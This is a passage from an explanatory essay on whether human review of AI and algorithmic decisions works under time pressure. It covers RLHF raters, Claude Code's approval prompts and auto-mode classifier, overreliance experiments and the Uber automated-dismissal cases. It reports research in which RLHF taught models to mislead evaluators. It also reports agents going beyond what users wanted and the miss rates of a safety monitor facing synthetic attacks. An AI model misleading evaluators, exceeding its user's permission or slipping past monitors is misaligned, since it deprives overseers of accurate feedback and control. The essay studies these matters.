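More than 60% of respondents said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because the target was too short, and a third did so every week. Skipping is better than guessing, but it leaves the longest and hardest answers to whoever is willing to rate them quickly. In December 2024, Google told contractors working on its Gemini chatbot that raters could no longer skip questions outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

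GlobalLogic's raters also face a form of agreement scoring, in which two raters who disagree meet to settle the difference. One rater told The Guardian that in practice the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answer. A rater who has spent the full 15 minutes finding an error can therefore be pressured to drop it by someone who never looked for it.

### What the model learns from hurried grades

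Raters who cannot check an answer have to judge it by what they can see, such as fluency, confidence and length. In an example with invented figures, raters choose between a plain answer that is right and a fluent one that is wrong. Those who check the facts always choose the right answer, while 70% of those who don't check choose the fluent one.

| Share of raters who check | Fluent wrong answer wins | Its score compared with the right answer's |
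|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 0.94 lower |
| 40% | 42% | 0.32 lower |
| 20% | 56% | 0.24 higher |

The wrong answer gets the higher score once fewer than about 29% of raters check. Training then pushes the chatbot towards fluent but wrong answers, even if a fifth of the raters still check carefully. Collecting more ratings would not help, because a large sample cancels out random mistakes but not a preference that most raters share.

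An experiment on RLHF supports part of this account. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares a model trained on an imperfect reward with one trained on a reward that always favoured correct answers. The perfect reward made the model more correct, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On question answering, that model had no incentive to explain itself well, and its unconvincing explanations left evaluators unsure. The imperfect reward raised approval much more, but it also raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The researchers conclude that it taught the model to exploit human weaknesses. Because the experiment varied the reward and not the evaluators' time, it doesn't show how much of a reward's flaw comes from time pressure.

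Google says that ratings don't directly affect its models. If that applies to all of them, it would rule out the simplest form of this problem. But companies also use ratings to decide whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. If raters reward fluency, a less accurate version can win that comparison.

Shorter handling times do not always mean worse grades. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people judged legal work whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied, so each pair had a known better answer. Choosing the better of two outputs took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring against a detailed list of criteria took 4.73 minutes. The quicker method was also better at identifying quality, but raters using it still chose the better output only 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers acknowledge that good legal answers may be longer and that people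 tend to prefer longer answers, so some raters may have chosen the better output because of its length.

The study measured these times without setting deadlines. It suggests that a company can save time by asking an easier question, but does not show what happens when the same rater has half as long to answer.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on the data company Mercor, reports that AI companies have nevertheless spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what a good answer must contain. They did so because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be very useful. One Mercor contractor spent several hours on each task, which others then reviewed. That leaves time to verify facts, but *JudgmentBench* suggests that a longer process with expert criteria can still produce a worse measure of quality.

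### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some raters leave the judgement to AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that contractors improving OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One said people did it "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Other contractors check for AI use, and one sign they look for is work finished very quickly.

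There is little evidence that deadlines are the motive, though they are an obvious one. One dismissed contractor told Cox they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work, but did not mention a timer. Another, who had worked for several AI companies, sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices weaken the training signal without favouring either answer, but if enough people deliberately pick the worst answer, they can reverse the signal.

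Employers can make copying harder by disabling copy and paste or showing the task as an image. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), these measures reduce chatbot use but do not eliminate it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they did make them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's.

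The researchers then used the influenced labels to grade language models. On some labels, a model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher than it was against labels from people who had worked unaided. A company that switched to influenced labels for grading would see a large rise in its model's score even if the model had not changed.

There is a case for letting AI do some of this work openly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers. Language models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with them less. A company might get more consistent labels from a model than from hurried crowd workers. But consistent labels can still be wrong, and a model cannot be relied on to catch errors it shares with the chatbot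 it is grading. A company that wants human ratings as an independent check loses that check when a rater secretly asks a chatbot.

### Approving an agent's commands

Software developers can test code by running it, so an AI that writes code gets clearer feedback than one that gives legal advice. But a command can pass this test and still do something nobody wanted, such as deleting the wrong database.

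Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. The rise may reflect a better agent, less attentive users, or a change in the mix of requests as people gave standing permission for more commands.

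The agent sets the pace by stopping until the user answers its approval request. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Answering 200 requests would take 100 minutes at 30 seconds each, or 10 minutes at 3 seconds each. Users who answer slowly face no penalty, but they delay their own work. Many users have reduced the number of requests or stopped them, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off.

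Anthropic notes that most requests are probably safe and routine, so a 97% approval rate could be reasonable. It needed commands for which the right decision was already known to find out whether users notice the dangerous ones.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated check.

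The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed.

| Dangerous commands | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
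| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If testers had reviewed every command in addition to auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. This would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where human review was most needed. That gap is unlikely to be chance, and the commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

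Most of the 3% of requests that users reject may not be dangerous. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users catch 13.6% of those, as the testers did. Out of 100,000 requests, users would reject 3,000, but only about 14 of these would be dangerous. Users may have good reasons for the other rejections, such as a change of mind.

Real developers may do better than the testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study and would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product that outperformed the testers. The post doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers refused, so their sensitivity in the signal detection sense (d′) is unknown. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, as users do in practice, their d′ would be about 0.8. Auto mode's would be about 3.9 if it blocked 0.4% of harmless commands, as an earlier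 version did in a separate test.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue or habit. People who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth request, which would exaggerate the decline. But even 17% is very low, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

### Letting software screen the requests

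Auto mode replaces most requests for approval with automated pre-screening. In the version Anthropic first described, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, as do edits within the project, which the user can inspect and undo later. A classifier examines all other actions in two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about any action the filter flags.

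The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. People who review an agent's work usually have no such protection.

The first stage blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, all of which the company treats as harmless. The second stage cut this to 0.4%. However, the full process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

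In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work, for example, may not expect it to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so an attentive user should be better than the software at judging whether they agreed to an action.

Screening is meant to save people's attention for such questions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the published rates, the classifier would flag about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. For a person who reviewed only those 48, about one action in six would be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead unseen, like abnormal cells outside the cervical imager's fields.

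Auto mode doesn't send all 48 to a person. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users are interrupted less often but have fewer chances to correct the classifier.

Data from real use also favour auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier projects. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, not all use.

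Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, some of which Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so this figure is a poor guide to how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

Whether auto mode makes someone safer depends on how carefully they would otherwise review commands. Software that catches 83% or 89% of dangerous commands greatly helps a person who catches 14%, but a person who catches 95% would be less safe relying on it alone. Anthropic's first post called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and the company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

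Between these extremes, the evidence favours screening actions over asking people to approve every one. There is weaker evidence that people pay more attention when they see fewer requests. Encouragingly, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Plans are easier to read and come up less often. But people may also reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

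### Reviewing the code itself

Screening an agent's commands does not check the quality of its code, and it can increase the amount that people have to review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the software. Auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, because the most productive developers may have adopted it first. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, research agents work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning, so engineers can start the day with a queue to review.

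Anthropic reported in an October 2026 filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions. In the same month, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two figures are compatible, because the first measures who wrote the code and the second measures whether a person was involved. Neither measures how closely anyone read the code, since even an engineer who types a single instruction has steered the change.

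The effect on review time depends on how much the total amount of code has grown. If engineers still write as much code as before and this is now 10% of the total, there is ten times as much to review. With the same hours for review, a change that used to get 30 minutes would get 3. If engineers write only a fifth as much as before, the total has doubled, and the change would get 15 minutes. If a company publishes only the share of its code written by AI, readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

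More time would not guarantee better review. *Looks Fine to Me* found that people can run tests diligently and still miss a hidden defect. An engineer who relies on the agent's own tests may approve faulty code because the tests contain the same mistake and therefore pass. Automated checks help most when someone writes them independently of the code they test.

A company could measure the catch rate by inserting known defects into a small sample of changes and removing them before the code takes effect. Anthropic's experiment did much the same for commands by altering only the text the tester saw. Varying the number of changes each engineer has to review each day would also show the reviewing pace at which the catch rate starts to fall.

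## Experiments that vary time and machine advice

An engineer who suddenly has ten times as much code to review is probably also working with a newer agent, on different projects. If they start to miss more defects, nobody can tell how much of the change is due to the pace. An experiment can isolate the effect of pace by choosing at random who gets less time and deciding in advance which machine advice will be wrong. Several such experiments have had hundreds of participants, compared with three in the Indianapolis study of technologists. But few participants in these experiments did the work for a living.

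### Logic puzzles against a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), online workers prescribed medicines for sick aliens. They had to work out the best medicine from the symptoms and rules given for each alien. An AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, a second-best one for 20% and a wrong one for the other 20%. Second-best answers earned half a point.

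In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some saw no timer, while others had a clock that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero, though they could still answer after that. Some saw the AI's advice straight away, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

| Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Bad advice followed |
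|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 86 | 66% | – |
| No AI | Yes | 44 | 51% | – |
| Advice shown at once | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Advice shown at once | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Answer first, then advice | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Answer first, then advice | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

The timer lowered the average score by 15 percentage points among people without the AI, but by only 3 among those who saw its advice at once. However, the second group also followed bad advice (second-best or wrong) much more often under the timer, and a reviewer is there to catch bad advice. This is hard to see in the average because most of the advice was good. The other figures imply that people under the timer scored at least 79% when the AI recommended the best medicine.

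Over 20 minutes, someone who saw the advice at once would finish about 29 puzzles with the timer and 16 without it. With the timer, they would earn about 22 points instead of 12, but would also follow about seven pieces of bad advice instead of two or three. Whether the faster pace is worth it depends on how much harm a bad decision does.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, switched the timer on and off every five minutes. The timer did not significantly increase how often people followed bad advice, apparently because those who had worked against it kept working fast when it was off. In the untimed blocks, people who saw the advice immediately averaged 48 seconds per puzzle, compared with 76 seconds for people in the main experiment who never saw a timer. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but people may keep habits formed under time pressure even in quieter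 periods.

### Deference or poorer judgement

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave 302 online workers a harder task, deciding whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People get this right only about 55% of the time. Each participant judged 24 reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 50 cents, but in the timed condition only if it came within 30 seconds. People rushed more than they needed to, taking an average of 20 seconds.

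Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, some also saw highlighted words, and some read a reason written by ChatGPT. Among those who read ChatGPT's reasons, the timer made people significantly less likely to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right. It also made them less likely to stick to a right answer when the AI was wrong. The timer had similar but weaker effects on the group that saw highlighted words.

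The fall on both measures means that people became worse at telling good advice from bad, a loss of sensitivity in signal detection terms. Haduong and Smith attribute the fall to greater reliance on the AI, but people who only deferred more would have corrected more of their own mistakes when the AI was right. Each person judged only eight reviews in each condition, so the evidence about any one person is limited.

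Experts showed a different pattern. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. Such estimates help laboratories decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and the researchers used a threshold of 25%. One way to measure the AI's influence is

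weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5 and crossed the threshold. In about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. Under the time limit, this was no more common, but the resulting errors were larger and experts relied more on the AI in general. On average, the AI still improved their accuracy and reduced the harm from the time limit.

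The 7%, about 39 of 560 estimates, understates how persuasive bad advice was, because the 560 include images on which the AI was right. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for four of the 20 images (a hypothetical figure), experts would have followed it there in 39 of 112 cases, or 35%. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may be normal variation between two estimates by the same person.

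### When following the machine pays

Pressure can improve results if it leads people to follow good advice. In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) had participants recommend jokes to simulated customers, based on how each customer had rated four other jokes. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* They played five rounds of five minutes, and earned more for better-liked jokes and shorter waits. In the busy version, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Some participants had help from a good algorithm, some from a poor one, and some had none.

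Participants used the algorithm more when it was good and when the queue was busy. The good algorithm improved their recommendations, while the poor one made them slightly worse. Only people with both a good algorithm and a busy queue worked faster than people without an algorithm, and in later rounds they increasingly accepted its choice by default. The experiment varied the algorithm's overall quality, so it cannot show how often people caught individual bad recommendations.

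Two features of the design probably encouraged people to use the algorithm. According to the instructions that Snyder and colleagues published, the button that revealed the algorithm's choice also selected it as the participant's answer. Participants also saw what they had earned from each customer, so they could learn whether the advice was good. An earlier version, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), found that the effect of a busy queue grew over time because more customers meant more feedback. A claims doctor who signs a denial rarely gets feedback that quickly.

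*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that controlled whether each piece of advice was right. The 1,372 participants answered reasoning questions, and many of them could ask a chatbot that had secret instructions to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, access to a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with having no chatbot, and access to a wrong one lowered it by 15.

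In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and half of them had a limit of 30 seconds per question, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Correct answers from the chatbot offset some of the harm from the time limit, while wrong answers reduced accuracy with or without the limit.

Based on the first experiment's figures, the chatbot would improve average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. An employer who measures only average accuracy could therefore conclude that people work well with a chatbot that is usually wrong.

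### Why the results conflict

Older experiments have had mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely on machines more. Rosbach and colleagues cite 2008 work by Rice and co-authors that found greater reliance, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey that found less. Rastogi and co-authors found that people with less time stayed closer to an AI's predictions of students' performance. But a study of how shoppers judge prices found that time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring, the influence of the first number a person sees.

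Part of the explanation may be the stage at which time runs short. People who have had little time to study a case have less reason to doubt the machine's answer, but people who have already decided and have only a few seconds to consider the advice may find it easier to keep their first answer. Cao and co-authors tested the two stages separately. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary of the results, less time before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the machine, while less time to revise it usually reduced reliance. A timer that covers both stages could therefore increase or reduce reliance.

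People also differ in how readily they follow bad advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, those who followed a lot of it in the first ten minutes tended to keep doing so in the next ten. The half who followed less of it scored higher than either the AI alone or people without AI, with or without the timer. The other half generally did no better than the AI alone. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more followed its mistakes more often, while those who enjoy hard thinking or scored higher on fluid intelligence followed them less often. Swaroop and colleagues found only weak links between personality and following bad advice, so an employer would do better to observe how reviewers handle known errors than to give them a questionnaire.

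### The power to adjust an estimate

People given the power to correct a machine may not use it well, even without a deadline. In an experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from people. The researchers had chosen human estimates that were almost identical to the model's.

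When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the estimates less accurate, although the drop was not statistically significant for the model's estimates. The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to change them by less.

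Random adjustments do the most damage to estimates that were nearly right, which are the ones these students were more likely to change. Suppose someone moves an estimate by 10 points in a random direction. If it was off by 20, it is now off by 10 or 30, and the average error is still 20. If it was off by 2, it is now off by 8 or 12, and the average error has risen to 10.

The students had only a short profile. A reviewer who can telephone a patient or inspect a shelf has information that the machine lacks, and should be better at spotting its large errors. *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025) reports preliminary findings from an experiment that adding a human overseer when an algorithm manages workers could improve both the decisions and workers' trust in them.

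### Written reasons from the AI

A common suggestion is to have the machine explain its recommendations so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. They had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 entries to a 2024 health competition. The reviewers worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, or with that recommendation and a written reason.

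Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Written reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria, but screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on matters of opinion when it gave reasons, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

Published accounts differ on whether this harmed their decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference version based on 3,002 decisions, reports that screeners with either kind of AI help did better than those without it, and that adding reasons made no further difference. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the latest version finds that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel wanted to keep.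 *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports the same result and suggests withholding reasons when people screen ideas.

Both versions report that people complied more with recommendations that came with reasons than with bare ones, but did not make better decisions. Decisions counted as better if they were closer to the panel's view, since nobody knows how the rejected ideas would have turned out.

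Explanations can also lead people to override an AI more often without making their overrides more accurate. In an experiment described in McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people checked an AI's guesses about whether short biographies belonged to teachers or professors. They overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words related to gender than when it highlighted words relevant to the job, but the extra overrides were no more accurate than the others.

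Haduong and Smith's results are an exception. Their participants were more accurate with ChatGPT's reasons than without any, even though ChatGPT would write a plausible reason for either verdict. But under time pressure, the reasons no longer helped people tell good advice from bad. Reviewers with a quota may therefore benefit less from explanations than people in an unhurried test.

### Making people slow down

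Deciding before seeing the machine's answer, which some radiologists recommend, also helped with the alien puzzles. Under the timer, people who answered first followed 44% of the bad advice, compared with 59% for people who saw the advice at once. Without the timer, the difference was small and not significant. Answering first added 14 seconds to each timed puzzle, so people would finish about a quarter fewer puzzles in the same time. People who answered first under the timer did not have a significantly higher average score, perhaps because they also ignored some good advice.

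Some of the improvement may have come from extra time rather than the order, because these participants got another 20 seconds to reconsider after their first answer. An exploratory analysis suggests that answering first most helps people who tend to follow bad advice. On hard puzzles under the timer, they scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice from the start. People who resisted bad advice gained little, so an employer could save time by asking for a first answer only from reviewers who tend to follow bad advice, and only on difficult items.

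Another option is to force a delay before the AI's advice appears. Haduong and Smith cite an experiment by Rastogi and co-authors in which this reduced anchoring. Buçinca and co-authors found in 2021 that designs that make people think before accepting advice reduce overreliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Reviewers who dislike a delay may look for ways around it, especially if it counts against their quota.

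Extra time doesn't help much if people cannot find the error. When Haduong and Smith took away 80 cents for each wrong answer, participants spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice. Their accuracy hardly changed, probably because many did not know how to recognise a fake review.

Late access to AI seems to help with thinking more generally. Time (2026) describes research in which people who had enough time did worse if they used AI early, partly because they remembered less and adopted its framing of the problem. Those who first thought for themselves engaged more deeply with opposing views. But this may not apply to people in a hurry. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) lists earlier experiments in creative writing and maths that favoured late access, and in all of them people had enough time.

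### Students and online workers as stand-ins

Trained staff resist bad advice somewhat better than online workers, at least in some tasks. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared the two groups on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, trained tutors also answered wrongly 66% of the time, and online workers 75.5%. The groups did not differ significantly when the AI explained its answer in words alone. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathology experts relied less on the AI, but expertise made no difference in Lane and colleagues' study.

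The high rate of flawed advice in these experiments probably also makes people look more vigilant than they would be at work. The AI's advice was less than ideal for 40% of the alien puzzles and wrong for half of the hotel reviews, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. A reviewer whose machine is wrong on 3% of items has much less reason to be, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that they will miss a larger share of the errors.

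The sessions were also short. The alien puzzles took 20 minutes, the jokes 25 and the hotel reviews about 30, so none of them shows what happens in the seventh hour of a shift. Participants risked losing a small bonus, while a moderator or warehouse manager may risk their job. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (2025), Liel and Zalmanson propose that people also conform to algorithms because their workplace treats the algorithms as legitimate. An employer's official system probably creates more of that pressure than a chatbot in an online study.

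These biases point in opposite directions, so the experiments are better evidence of how time pressure can change behaviour than of how many errors a trained reviewer will miss. An employer could measure its own reviewers' miss rate directly by randomly assigning them to different paces for whole shifts. It would need about 385 machine errors at each pace to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence. If 3% of items were wrong and each item took a minute to review, that would take about 27 eight-hour shifts at that pace, or more if reviewers differed greatly.

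## The legal test: when human involvement counts as meaningful

Courts deciding whether a person really reviewed a machine's decision rarely have a measured miss rate, so they rely on what the company can show about its staff. Four Uber drivers challenged their dismissals in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's staff had given three of the four dismissals little more than a symbolic review.

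### How Uber dismissed the drivers

Uber told each driver that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. The drivers worked in Britain and Portugal, and the staff who handled their cases worked in an office in Krakow.

Uber described a two-step process. Software called ERAF first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of a risk team then investigated, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's signal. The law firm De Clercq reports that both had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found the human intervention meaningful.

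Requiring two people to agree can be a strong safeguard. If each of them independently recognised 60% of false flags, only 16% of the innocent drivers whom the software flagged would lose their accounts. If each recognised 10%, the figure would be 81%. If the second person always copied the first, the second review would add no protection. A court can't determine which of these situations applies from a description of the procedure alone.

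### What the appeal court looked for

The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the staff had done. Uber did not explain how the staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Uber also did not make clear the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge, according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from the organisation that brought the case. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. The judges concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

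The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

It makes sense to look for an interview, because a driver accused of taking a detour may know about a closed road that the software missed, but an interview is only an indirect sign of careful review. An interviewer may have already made up their mind, and an analyst who never speaks to the driver may catch a false flag from the trip records. The court found that Uber had failed to show that the Krakow staff did not approve everything, but it did not find that they had. Nothing in the published summaries suggests that the judges asked how many flags each employee handled, how long they spent on each one or how many they rejected.

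The finding also determined who could demand an explanation. EU law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and the court limited this right to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. It rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified refusing to disclose anything. The three drivers, but not the fourth, were entitled to learn which factors had counted and roughly how much weight each had.

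*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch case note, criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's regulator had granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. The Dutch reading also gives companies an incentive to make human review just good enough to satisfy a court, since they then escape both the restrictions on automated decisions and the duty to explain them.

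### Penalties and an €825 million fine

Uber did not give two of the drivers the explanation the court had ordered. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court put the accumulated penalties at €584,000, rising by €4,000 a day. According to a statement from the drivers' union ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, but nothing about how the software reached its result.

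In a separate case in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. Software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and blocked others, sometimes permanently, because of low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the case gives little guidance on how much review is enough.

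The authority treated even a temporary block on a driver as a decision in its own right, because the driver stops earning at once. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. On that view, a careful check three days later may end the block, but it cannot correct the failure to review it beforehand.

Uber disputes the findings, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes the temporary fraud suspensions. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates from Uber's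 turnover that the fine is about 46% of the legal maximum. Uber has appealed, and the courts had not made a final decision as of October, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

In a collective action over pay filed in the Netherlands, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* alleges that Uber's software unlawfully decides which rides drivers are offered and what they earn, without human review of either. Economists hired by the claimants estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. If the claim succeeds, human review is an unlikely remedy, because someone who spent 30 seconds on each fare could check only 960 in an eight-hour shift, and passengers would have to wait for each check.

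### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Both Uber cases depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

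European regulators' guidelines do not count token review as human involvement, because otherwise a company could escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a signature. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

A reviewer who has full power to override the software but only seconds for each item meets the authority requirement and may meet the competence requirement. Considering all the relevant data is harder, and how much harder depends on the item. Cigna's doctors, who saw no patient records, would almost certainly fail this requirement if the GDPR applied to them, but nineteen seconds might be enough to read a two-line post and the comment it answers. The guidelines set no minimum time, and a company could argue that its software had already put the relevant data on one screen.

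In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the bank did. If the court had agreed, the bank could have said that its clerk made the decision, and neither company would have had to explain the score.

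Under this test, a clerk's power to override the score matters less than what the clerk does with it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all loan applications. A clerk who always follows the score draws strongly on it, whether each decision takes ten seconds or an hour. This is the closest EU law comes to holding that a reviewer with only seconds per item is not meaningfully involved, though the reasoning is not based on time.

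The test has the same weakness as the override rate, because even a diligent clerk will nearly always follow a score that is nearly always right. It is also unsettled how far the ruling applies when one company both produces the score and acts on it, as Uber did with its fraud flags. The court was concerned about a gap between two companies, but its reasoning about heavy reliance would also apply to the Krakow team.

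### Britain's definition of meaningful involvement

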